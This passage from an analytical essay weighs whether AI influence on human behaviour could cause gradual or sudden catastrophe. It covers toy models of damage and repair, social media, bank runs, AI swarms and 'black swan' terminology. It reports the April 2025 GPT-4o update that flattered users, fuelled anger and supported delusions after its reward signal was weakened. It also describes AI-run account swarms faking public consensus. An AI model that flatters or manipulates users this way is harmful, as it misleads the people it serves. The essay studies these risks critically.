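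The complaint about feedback is somewhat unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of gradual decline includes local recoveries, and she says that society becomes less able to correct itself as damage accumulates. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the problem and organise against it, and devote a section to checks and balances. A better criticism is that both papers assume correction will eventually fail, without showing that it must.

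People can also resist a harmful change without reversing it. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of their revolt were often short-lived. He expects that conflict over AI could turn violent and that a failed uprising could strengthen the people it was meant to remove. He also warns against survivorship bias. Past societies often corrected course in time, but that does not guarantee that ours would when faced with AI with superior cognitive abilities. His objection is therefore strong against a smooth, uniform slide into disaster, but it does not rule out a more turbulent route.

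Influence over behaviour poses a particular problem for his argument, because people resist only what they notice and dislike. Someone who loses a job to AI notices the loss, but someone like Bob, in the earlier example, whose feed has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, may be pleased with the result. Jedlička expects attachment to AI companions to turn some users into defenders of the technology, while others resent it as a threat to their freedom. The strength of the resistance would depend partly on which reaction is more common, which he doesn't estimate.

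### A toy model of damage and repair

Much of this dispute is about whether damage happens faster than repair, which is easier to see with numbers. The following is a toy model with invented numbers, so it can't predict anything. Let R be a society's resilience, starting at 100. Each year AI causes d points of damage, and the society restores a fraction k of everything it has lost so far:

next year's R = R − d + k(100 − R)

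Resilience (R) stops falling when yearly repair equals yearly damage, which happens at R = 100 − d/k. If AI does the same yearly damage to two societies (d = 2), the one that repairs a tenth of its losses each year (k = 0.1) settles at 80, and the one that repairs 3 per cent (k = 0.03) settles at about 33.

| Years | R with fast repair (k = 0.1) | R with slow repair (k = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8 | 90.6 |
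| 10 | 87.0 | 82.5 |
| 30 | 80.8 | 60.1 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 36.5 |

After five years the two societies look almost the same, so someone who measured only the early damage would have little idea which was heading for serious trouble.

This version of the model favours Jedlička's side, because yearly repair increases as the damage gets worse. It also rules out permanent collapse, since R climbs back towards 100 whenever the damage stops. Kasirzadeh and Bales think damage weakens the capacity for repair. We can include this by letting k fall with resilience, so that k = 0.1 × R/100. The society still repairs a tenth of its losses each year when it is healthy, but only a twentieth when R is 50.

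With d = 2, this society settles at about 72. But if a sudden shock pushes it below about 28, it keeps falling to zero, even after the shock ends and with yearly damage no worse than before. Repair can never exceed 2.5 points a year in this version, so if d rises above 2.5, the society declines to zero without any shock. At zero it can no longer repair itself, so stopping the damage doesn't help. But the decline can be slow. It takes more than 250 years if d is 2.6 and about 50 years if d is 4, which would give people a long time to respond.

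So the same yearly damage can leave a society stable or ruin it, depending on how quickly people repair the damage and whether they get worse at repairing it. None of the three accounts estimates either factor. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, describes systems that break down quickly and recover slowly because the failure of a few parts spreads to others. He adds that the same kind of feedback can also speed up recovery, so the repair rate could rise or fall after a crisis.

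Some researchers have put numbers into more detailed models. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year through erosion and 9 per cent a year through disuse. It takes these rates from research on subjects such as outsourcing and skill loss, and tests a range of other values. Some of that research found losses of 10 per cent or more a month, which would exceed 70 per cent in a year if they continued, so choosing a yearly rate requires a lot of judgement. A society's future also depends just as much on how quickly it rebuilds capacity, which these rates do not cover.

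### Social media as a test case

Social media provides the longest record of AI shaping behaviour on a large scale. The feed experiments found modest effects on political opinions, but the experiments lasted weeks or months, while people have been using feeds for many years. Harm could build up too gradually for such experiments to detect.

Li and colleagues call this problem "trajectory neglect". They argue that safety work focuses mostly on vivid disasters and single outputs that are clearly bad, so it underestimates harms that depend on a long history of use. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, and a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would approve them all, but after many conversations the user may find it hard to consider any other explanation.

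Research on social media gives this argument some support. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. Another study found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. An overall average would not show these differences.

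There is less evidence on chatbots, and it is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which three weeks of repeated conversations with sycophantic AI affected where people sought advice and made human interaction less satisfying. But they report that the updated version of the four-week ChatGPT trial found no significant effects of the type of conversation or of whether people typed or spoke. They don't assume that repeated use is harmful or claim that slow harms are as severe as existential ones.

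Sceptics can reply that people have said similar things about almost every new medium. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* recalls that critics in the 18th and 19th centuries thought novels were ruining young minds, and that critics in the early 20th century worried that radio was crowding out reading and would create a mass culture without dissent. People now complain that the young don't read enough. According to the same study, personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *Social media and moral panics* adds penny dreadfuls, pinball machines and comic books to the list. It also argues that social media makes societies more prone to panic, so social media may be causing some of the alarm about its own feeds.

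This history is a good reason not to treat public alarm as evidence of harm, but a weaker reason to think that feeds and chatbots are safe. The alarm about radio may have faded because radio did little damage, because people learned to live with it, or because the people who remembered life without it died. A list of panics that came to nothing also leaves out the technologies whose dangers people noticed too late. Jedlička cites fossil fuels, which societies depended on long before most people understood their effect on the climate.

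Social media has not caused a civilisation to collapse, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic versions of the accumulative view. But we can't tell from this whether the damage was small or societies repaired it quickly. Chatbots might do more damage because they can respond directly to a person's doubts, and societies might repair it more slowly because the conversations are private. Far fewer people are in a position to correct a chatbot than a newspaper, whose competitors can point out its errors in public.

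### From individuals to institutions

All of these accounts require changes in individuals to weaken the institutions that would normally correct mistakes. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this could happen with present or near-term AI, even if every model does what its users want.

One danger is that people who consult the same few models will start to make the same mistakes. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all take their answer from one model that is right 60 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 60 per cent. The loss would be smaller in practice, because real voters read the same newspapers and talk to one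 another, so they have never been fully independent.

Models might also do nearly the opposite and drive people further apart by confirming whatever each user already believes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, and that both could happen together. The theory is therefore hard to test, because either more agreement or more polarisation could fit it.

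Their argument about public offices is more concrete. Writing an appeal or a comment on a proposed law used to take time, which limited how many an office received. AI can now produce thousands of plausible ones at almost no cost, and officials may have a legal duty to process them. After the 2020 election, activists flooded American election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections to deal with them. The activists did this without advanced AI, so the case shows that offices are vulnerable to floods of requests, but not how much worse AI would make the problem.

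Harmful effects can also be corrected quickly. When users complained in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI withdrew the update. Faked messages can take longer to correct. In January 2024 an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the calls to show that faking a message has become almost free, while investigating and correcting it is still slow.

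The evidence therefore becomes weaker at each step from a changed mind to a ruined civilisation:

| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI changes what individual people think | Many randomised experiments, mostly with small or moderate effects |
| The changes build up with repeated use | A few trials lasting weeks, with mixed results; the effects of single political conversations mostly fade |
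| Changed individuals weaken institutions | Plausible mechanisms and isolated cases, some without advanced AI |
| Weakened institutions repair damage more slowly | Historical parallels such as the pandemic, but no measurements for AI |
| The damage becomes permanent | Conjecture |

Better measurement could strengthen or weaken the case for the middle of this chain. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and how many people have close relationships with AI. These would measure how much influence people are losing. To learn whether repair is getting slower, researchers could track how long it takes to correct a widely believed falsehood, clear a flood of automated complaints or withdraw a harmful model.

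## Could AI influence on behaviour cause a sudden shock?

In a gradual catastrophe, damage outpaces repair for years, while a sudden one would require AI to push very many people in the same direction at about the same time. The experiments on persuasion and mental health provide little evidence about how likely a sudden catastrophe is, because they measured average effects over a few weeks, usually with models that didn't change. Two technologies can cause the same average harm per year even if one harms a similar number of people every year and the other does half its damage in a single year.

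### Steady harm and shared shocks

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of coming to serious harm because of it (these numbers are invented). If the cases are independent, meaning that harm to one person doesn't change another's risk, there will be about 100,000 cases a year. The standard deviation of the yearly total is about 316, so almost every year would have between 99,000 and 101,000 cases.

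A shared shock is one change, such as a model update, that affects very many users at the same time and in the same direction. Suppose that in one year in a hundred, a shared shock raises everyone's chance of harm to 0.5 per cent. That year has 5 million cases. The long-run average can still be 100,000 if ordinary years have about 50,500:

0.99 × 50,500 + 0.01 × 5,000,000 ≈ 100,000

| | Independent harms | With a shared shock |
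|---|---|---|
| Average cases per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases in an ordinary year | About 100,000 | About 50,500 |
| Cases in the worst year in a hundred | About 101,000 | 5 million |
| Standard deviation | About 316 | About 492,000 |

This danger could easily be missing from past data. Any ten-year period has a 90 per cent chance of containing no shock, so someone who studied one would probably conclude that the chatbot harms about 50,000 people a year. That estimate is half the true average, and it leaves out the possibility of a year in which the chatbot harms 5 million.

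The difference comes from the correlation between users, written ρ, which measures how far harm to one person goes together with harm to another. With N users who each have an average chance p of harm, the variance of the yearly total (the square of its standard deviation) is:

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

In the example, ρ is about 0.0024, far too small for an ordinary trial to detect. But the formula multiplies ρ by nearly a billion, which makes the standard deviation about 1,500 times larger. Adding users makes independent harms more predictable as a share of the total, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a shared shock.

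The example shows that an average can hide a disaster, but it doesn't show that this average does. Raising the risk from its level in ordinary years to 0.5 per cent would be a hundredfold increase, and nobody has shown that a change to a chatbot can cause an increase that large.

### The GPT-4o update

The best real example of a shared shock began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started a two-day release of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

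As well as flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. That many people might have encountered the new behaviour, though some of them won't have opened ChatGPT during those few days. OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update harmed.

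OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded well. Users tend to enjoy sycophancy, so their approval is a poor way to detect it.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old model back first and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday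 29 April.

The episode lasted about five days, and duration greatly affects the total harm. At the invented shock rate of 0.5 per cent a year, 500 million users would suffer 2.5 million cases in a year but only about 34,000 in five days. Central control made both the exposure and the correction possible. One company changed the behaviour of a product used by hundreds of millions of people in two days, then reversed the change almost as quickly. Nobody can withdraw a rumour that way. But restoring the old model did not help people who had already acted on the changed model's bad advice.

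It also helped that people could see the fault and complain about it. They might take months to notice a slight political slant, or a small tendency to discourage people from seeing a doctor. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, and let volunteers try some updates early. It accepts that its tests won't catch everything.

### Similar words and similar actions

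People who use the same few models might also come to react alike even without a model update. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that people had begun to use more of the words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", "realm" and "meticulous", even on religious podcasts. Hiromu Yakura, one of the researchers, thinks people could lose some of the diversity of their language, which could in turn change how they think.

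This is good evidence that some speech has become more alike, although some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot helped write. It is much weaker evidence that ideas have become more alike, because two people can both use the word "delve" when discussing tax policy and reach opposite conclusions. It also does not show that people's actions have become correlated.

Researchers could test for correlated action by giving people the same decision at the same time, letting some groups consult one model and others a mixture of models, and counting how often the members of each group made the same choice. The closest experiments so far are in finance and study decisions made by AI agents, not people.

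### Rumours and bank runs

Banks are vulnerable to sudden shocks because many people doing the same thing at once can ruin them. A bank cannot turn all its assets into cash quickly. If too many customers withdraw their money, it has to sell assets at a discount, and the losses may ruin it. Anyone who expects others to withdraw therefore has a good reason to go first, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. In 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

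For the study in that headline, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed AI-generated rumours about banks to 500 UK residents, according to Tech Monitor. About 34 per cent said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 per cent said they were somewhat likely to. The researchers estimated that every £10 spent on social media adverts could move up to £1 million in deposits.

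That estimate combines average deposits and advertising costs with assumptions about how many people would see the adverts. It also relies on what people said they would do, and someone who sees a rumour about their bank in real life can look for a denial before moving any money. The top rate is hard to believe at large scale, because it implies that £500,000 of adverts could empty a bank with £50 billion in deposits. The OECD's AI incidents monitor classed the study as a hazard rather than an incident (*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, 2025), because it described a credible risk but no harm.

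Real runs suggest that rumours matter most when a bank is already weak. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) reviews research that identified 22 banks with run-like withdrawals in March 2023. These banks tended to have weak balance sheets. A small number of large depositors drove the runs, so a campaign aimed at ordinary savers might miss the customers whose withdrawals matter most. Other research found that Twitter activity helped fuel the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

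Rajan and Ruaño also simulated bank runs, using a language model to play the depositors, as a proof of concept rather than a calibrated forecast. Runs became more likely and faster when depositors had more contact with one another, even though the bank's finances were the same.

An AI rumour could cause a major run only if it reached people with large deposits, convinced them before the bank or its regulator could respond, and hit a bank that couldn't meet the withdrawals. Deposit insurance gives most small savers little reason to run, and central banks can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. Banks can also monitor rumours alongside unusual withdrawals. Revolut told Reuters that it monitors threats in real time, and its head of financial crime thought an industry-wide event unlikely but possible.

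### When everyone has the same adviser

AI could also cause a bank run without a rumour, by giving many people the same advice. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) mentions an Ant Group assistant that recommends investments to tens of millions of Alipay users, and tests what happens when AI agents make the decisions themselves. In each simulation, 15 agents had money in one bank and chose over 12 rounds whether to withdraw it. The bank could survive if enough of them left their money in.

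When the agents could not communicate, the bank failed in 77 per cent of simulations across seven leading models, though nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. The failure rate fell to 26 per cent when they could form coalitions that committed members to leave their money in the bank.

The 77 per cent figure is not an estimate for real banks, because the researchers set the bank's finances so that it could either survive or fail. Every simulation also used one model for all its agents. Without simulations that mix models, we can't tell whether sharing a model caused the runs or whether any group of cautious depositors would have run on the bank.

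Evidence from a different kind of decision is more reassuring. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) used AI agents to repeat a trading experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. Traders herd when they ignore their own clue and copy the crowd. The AI agents followed their own clue in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals.

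The two results are compatible. A private clue about an asset is useful whatever other investors do, but a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw too. AI advisers might therefore make bubbles less likely but still speed up a run on a weak bank.

Hansen and Lee also found that the models all made very few rational decisions when a red signal meant good news and a green one meant bad news. Thousands of traders relying on the same model could make such a mistake at the same time. The experiment did not test this, because it studied whether agents copy one another.

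Regulators already take the general problem seriously. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* points out that firms' collective behaviour can endanger the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well. In April 2026 the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a parliamentary committee that firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in a way that posed a risk to the whole system, though the risk could grow rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank is working on simulations to study when AI trading agents might herd. The UK government can also designate important technology suppliers for special oversight, but it had not yet designated any when Breeden wrote.

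Three months later the Bank said that the risk from AI had increased. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the threats are a possible stock market bubble, weaker cybersecurity and AI companies' debts. Any of these could cause a financial shock even if no chatbot gave anyone advice.

### Faked public agreement

A malicious AI swarm is a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep separate identities, pursue a shared aim and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that a swarm could fake a consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it, so thousands of invented citizens might persuade someone who would resist a single chatbot. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages,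 which made them easier to detect.

Much of the harm in this scenario would be slow, as fake members settle into a community and shift its discussions. The harm would be sudden if whoever controlled the accounts used them all at once, for example to spread a false claim of fraud on election night. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and say that platform design and public scepticism could reduce them.

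There is still no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They describe four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary political messages.
2. People direct a set of invented personas.
3. AI agents adapt a campaign to the public's response, with less supervision.
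4. A swarm revises its own intermediate goals and keeps the campaign going.

They treat the last level as speculative and expect teams of people and AI to come before it, because people can supply local knowledge and accounts that others already trust. In one state-backed campaign, the operators published more articles after they adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

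But publishing more does not guarantee an audience. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could make such an operation cheaper and more adaptable, but to cause a sudden shock it would still have to reach people outside that small group, convince them, and get them to act at about the same time.

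Platforms look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. A swarm of AI-run accounts could avoid some of these checks by varying its wording and timing, and the checks could wrongly flag a genuine protest, which can also produce a burst of similar posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose constant monitoring with public audits, and optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm. They expect these measures to make attacks harder and more expensive, but not to stop them all. Platforms have mixed incentives, since fake accounts inflate their engagement figures but could eventually drive real users away.

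Experts disagree about which safeguard is most effective. In the survey *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026), 30 per cent chose government regulation as the most effective measure and 15 per cent chose it as the least effective. For media literacy, the figures were 26 and 24 per cent.

### False information in a military crisis

False information could do the most damage when leaders have very little time to check it. If two hostile countries had their forces on alert, a faked video of one attacking the other could lead the public in the second country to demand retaliation. Their government might then move its missiles, and its opponent might see this and prepare to strike first. Persuasion usually fades within months, but that would not prevent this, because people would only have to believe the video for an hour.

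The available evidence comes from internal wars. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues studied Mali and Ethiopia, where online propaganda has become part of the conflict. In Mali, the army, armed groups and foreign governments promote rival accounts of the fighting, and early reports from the front often rely on sources that nobody can confirm. During Ethiopia's Tigray conflict, people used some hashtags to spread hate speech and dehumanising language. These cases show that false and hostile claims spread easily in wartime, and did so before advanced AI agents were widely available. They do not show an AI fake starting a war or leading one state to attack another.

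For that to happen, the fake would have to reach decision-makers, or make the public so angry that decision-makers felt forced to respond. They would then have to act before checking it against radar, satellite images and reports from their own commanders. Contacting the other government could also expose the fake, although its denial would do little to persuade them if the two sides already distrusted each other. Militias and local mobs are easier to mislead because they have none of these ways to check.

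In parts of Africa, limited internet access gives some protection against online rumours. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region were online in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. But radio programmes and word of mouth can spread an online rumour to people who are offline, and a correction posted online may never reach them. AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes convincing fakes harder to write but also harder for automated moderation to find. Some governments respond to conflict by shutting down the internet, which can slow a rumour but makes it harder for people to find out that it is false.

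## Is "black swan" the right name for this risk?

Europeans once believed that all swans were white, because every swan they had seen was white. The discovery of black swans in Australia overturned a belief that thousands of years of sightings had seemed to confirm. Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, uses this story to introduce his theory of extreme events in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. He gives three criteria for a black swan:

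- Rarity: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility.
- Extreme impact: its consequences are very large, whether good or bad.
- Hindsight: after it happens, people come up with explanations that make it seem predictable.

His examples include the First World War, the 1987 stock market crash and the spread of the internet.

### Applying the criteria to AI

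The general danger of AI influence does not meet the rarity criterion. Harris described it in 2019 and Harari in 2023, and both could cite events that had already happened. Journalists often use the term more loosely. heise's *AI as a black swan* reports on experts whom Politico magazine asked about unpredictable events that might happen in 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, named AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfakes, and the futurist Amy Webb named false information designed to disrupt financial markets. Both warnings were reasonable, but an expert who names an event in a magazine gives readers a reason to expect it. Deepfake fraud had also already happened, reportedly costing one employer in Hong Kong $25 million.

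No harm from AI influence has yet come close to the scale of a global catastrophe. Taleb doesn't set a minimum for extreme impact, and he applies the term even to events in one person's life, such as a betrayal. By that standard, a delusion reinforced by a chatbot could be a black swan for the user's family, but a black swan for society as a whole would have to be a much larger event.

The term "black swan" is awkward for warnings because nobody can apply the hindsight criterion until an event has happened, and because describing a particular event in advance makes it less of a black swan. Researchers have already published explanations for many AI disasters that haven't happened. After a real disaster, people could quote whichever warning matched it and forget the rest.

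Taleb adds in a footnote that a highly expected event not happening is also a black swan. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so people might expect any company to be able to withdraw a faulty model. But a company can't recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download, so a similar fault in one of those models could surprise people.

### Surprising to whom?

According to Taleb, whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knows. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who carried them out. He also uses the example of a turkey's slaughter, which the butcher expects but the turkey does not.

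Whether AI influence is a black swan depends on whose expectations we mean, and at what time. If someone used a swarm of fake accounts to start a panic on election night, voters might be completely surprised, researchers who study such swarms less so, and the person running the accounts not at all. An AI company might know from private tests that an update makes people more suspicious of doctors, while its users have no idea.

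"Black swan" may still be the right name for this risk, even though people have warned about it publicly since 2019. Someone who paid attention to the warnings could expect the danger in general without expecting the event that occurs, its timing or its form. For example, someone who expects AI to spread political lies could still be astonished by a bank run that began when chatbots gave millions of customers the same honest advice.

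There is a similar disagreement about the 2001 attacks. An article from GARP, an association of risk managers, reports that the insurance broker Aon classes them as a grey swan, a known possibility that people considered unlikely. Aon's reason is that the threat of a large al-Qaeda attack was well known. Taleb would presumably answer that people did not expect hijackers to fly airliners into skyscrapers.

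This reply, if taken far enough, would make every event a black swan, since nobody predicts the exact minute of a car crash. The missing details matter only if they change how people should prepare. Researchers had published evidence of sycophancy in chatbots by 2023, which was reason enough to test the April 2025 update for it, even though nobody could have predicted the date. The update surprised OpenAI, but the surprise was avoidable. A new kind of influence that existing tests couldn't detect and existing safeguards couldn't stop would be a better candidate for a black swan.

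An expected danger can still do serious harm, because people often fail to act on dangers they know about. In 2019 the World Health Organization warned that the world was not prepared for a pandemic, and governments were still unready when COVID-19 arrived. Taleb sometimes writes as though an expected danger could do little harm. He claims, for example, that the 2001 attacks would not have happened if people had found them reasonably conceivable the day before.

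### Dangers that people can see coming

A grey swan is a danger that people can imagine and whose chances they can roughly estimate, so they should have a plan for it. Shackell's examples in *Could a ‘grey swan’ event bring down the AI revolution?* include deepfakes that imitate military commands or spread panic through fake broadcasts. A faulty update to a popular chatbot also fits the definition, because this has happened at least once and could happen again on a larger scale.

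Michele Wucker's 2016 book *The Gray Rhino* is about obvious dangers that people ignore. The difficulty with a grey rhino is getting people to act, and a better forecast may not help much. The need for chatbots to give good answers to suicidal users fits this description. OpenAI estimates that many such users already talk to ChatGPT every week, so it doesn't need to forecast whether one will do so tomorrow.

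A creeping crisis develops slowly and gets too little attention. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space, shows itself in earlier events, and gets an inadequate response from authorities. One of their examples is the growth of social media, which they link to echo chambers and disinformation campaigns. The gradual erosion of trust that Kasirzadeh fears AI could cause would also fit this definition.

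The slow pace gives authorities time to act. But Boin and colleagues warn that dealing with one symptom can make people lose interest in the underlying threat. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, for example, it ended one visible episode of flattery, but people still tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A creeping crisis therefore needs sustained attention, even after one symptom has been fixed.

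It is hard to test a claim that something is a creeping crisis. Boin and colleagues say that such a crisis has no clear beginning or end, so if no serious harm appears for ten years, someone can always reply that the crisis is still developing.

### Rare combinations

Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, connects the two images with two kinds of uncertainty. A black swan represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. It surprises people because they didn't know it could happen. A perfect storm represents aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. People know about each ingredient, but the ingredients rarely occur together. She argues that people in government and industry have used both images as excuses to wait for an accident before acting on the risk.

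Analysts can estimate the chance of a perfect storm beforehand if they know which events would combine to cause it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any week there is a 1 per cent chance that two hostile countries have their forces on alert, a 5 per cent chance that a convincing fake video of an attack spreads widely, and a 2 per cent chance that the direct line between the governments fails. If the three are independent, they would coincide about once in 100,000 weeks, or 1,900 years.

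But a crisis gives people a reason to fake videos and attack communications. If an alert raises the chance of a fake to 80 per cent and the chance of a communications failure to 25 per cent, all three will coincide about once every 500 weeks, or just under ten years. Most of the danger then comes from the links between the three events, which someone who studied each one separately would miss.

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes unmonitored interactions between automated systems whose operators may not know about one another. These interactions can escalate quickly into a market crash or a disruption of energy supplies. A chatbot's financial advice, a feed that promotes alarming posts and a trading program might each work as intended but together cause a panic. This would be a perfect storm to someone who monitored all three systems, but closer to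 a black swan for each of the companies running them.

An event can also change category as people learn about it. *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), a Stanford press release about Paté-Cornell's work, describes true black swans as extremely rare and gives the AIDS virus as an example. Boin and colleagues use AIDS as an example of a creeping crisis, because American politicians ignored it for years while people were dying. Both descriptions can be right, because the epidemic continued after the virus was no longer a surprise. A new form of harmful AI influence could likewise surprise everyone at first and then become a danger that people neglect.

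### Dragon kings

In many systems, a few extreme events cause much of the total harm, a pattern known as a fat tail. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, gives the example of identity theft. Above a certain size, the chance that an incident has more than x victims is roughly proportional to x^(−0.7). Incidents with ten times as many victims are therefore about a fifth as common, but together they harm about twice as many people.

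Sornette argues that black swan theory is wrong about some extreme events, which he calls dragon kings. They are even larger than the pattern of smaller events predicts, because an extra mechanism, often feedback, has amplified them. Paris, for example, is several times too large to fit the pattern of other French cities, which he explains by centuries of centralised government. He attributes to black swan theory the view that the largest events follow the same pattern as smaller ones and may have the same causes. On that view, a great earthquake is a small one that didn't stop, so nothing would distinguish the two in advance.

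His example from finance is closer to the problem with AI. The Nasdaq index fell 10 per cent in a day about once every four years, or roughly one trading day in 1,000. If each day's fall were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and happen about once in 4 million years. Crashes that large have happened many times in recent decades, because big losses can depend on one another and come in bursts. Correlation between chatbot users similarly makes shared shocks more likely.

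The dragon king and black swan ideas conflict less than *Prediction* (2010) suggests when it presents the dragon king as a "frontal refutal" of the black swan claim, because Sornette describes how an event comes about and Taleb describes what an observer knows. For example, a bank run can build up through feedback that specialists could measure and still surprise the bank's customers.

If Sornette is right, people should look for warning signs. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he recommends monitoring how much of a market's movement comes from within the market, whether growth is accelerating, and how strongly people's behaviour is linked. He says his group successfully warned of the 2006 peak in US house prices and major falls in Chinese shares. To judge the method, we would also need to know how often it gave false alarms. It is hard to apply to AI because there haven't been enough panics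 to establish what an ordinary one looks like.

Different harms from AI influence fit different categories. The last column of this table gives evidence that would count against each choice:

| Possible harm | Category | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes a popular chatbot flatter everyone | Grey swan | Such updates turn out to be common |
| Chatbots give bad answers to people in crisis | Grey rhino | Companies and regulators are already dealing with it well |
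| People gradually lose trust in one another | Creeping crisis | Trust stays steady over many years of heavy AI use |
| A fake video of an attack spreads while armies are on alert and the direct line is down | Perfect storm | A fake video is enough to start a war by itself |
| Customers with the same AI adviser all flee a weak bank | Dragon king | Large AI-driven runs follow the same pattern as small ones |
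| AI influences people in a way nobody has described | Black swan | An earlier warning or test covered it |

### Kolt's algorithmic black swans

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) uses "black swan" for large-scale harms from unsafe AI. These include failures of critical infrastructure and AI-designed chemical weapons, as well as manipulation of the information environment and distortion of society's values. He expects surprises because AI models sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and harms can appear just as suddenly. He also argues that companies have little incentive to prevent harms that are spread across society, because other people suffer them.

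The term fits some of these harms much better than others. It fits poorly for the gradual erosion of institutions and values, which Kolt illustrates with feeds that push users towards more extreme preferences to make their clicks easier to predict. He writes that this is "not a speculative prediction" and that people have known for over a decade that AI systems can manipulate preferences. He overstates the evidence, because the evidence that feeds plan such changes still comes from simulations. But if he were right, this harm would be even less like a black swan, since it would be well known as well as gradual.

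His historical examples have a similar problem. He lists COVID-19 as a black swan, while Shackell and Aon call it a grey one. Taleb himself calls it a white swan, because he thought a pandemic was almost certain to happen eventually.

Kolt's recommendations are useful whichever term he uses. He recommends that governments try to anticipate large harms, use several kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail together, and choose methods that still work as AI spreads. He also wants them to keep testing new kinds of regulation and to give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. One of his proposals is to pay people to find dangerous faults in AI systems. Regulators could plant some faults and see whether anyone reported them.

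### Lee and colleagues on misperception

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) defines the term mathematically. It argues that black swans, which people often blame on a world that changes unpredictably, can also occur in an unchanging world that people misperceive. Informally, it defines a black swan as an event that people think is impossible, although it has a small chance of happening, and whose result they think would be better than it really is.

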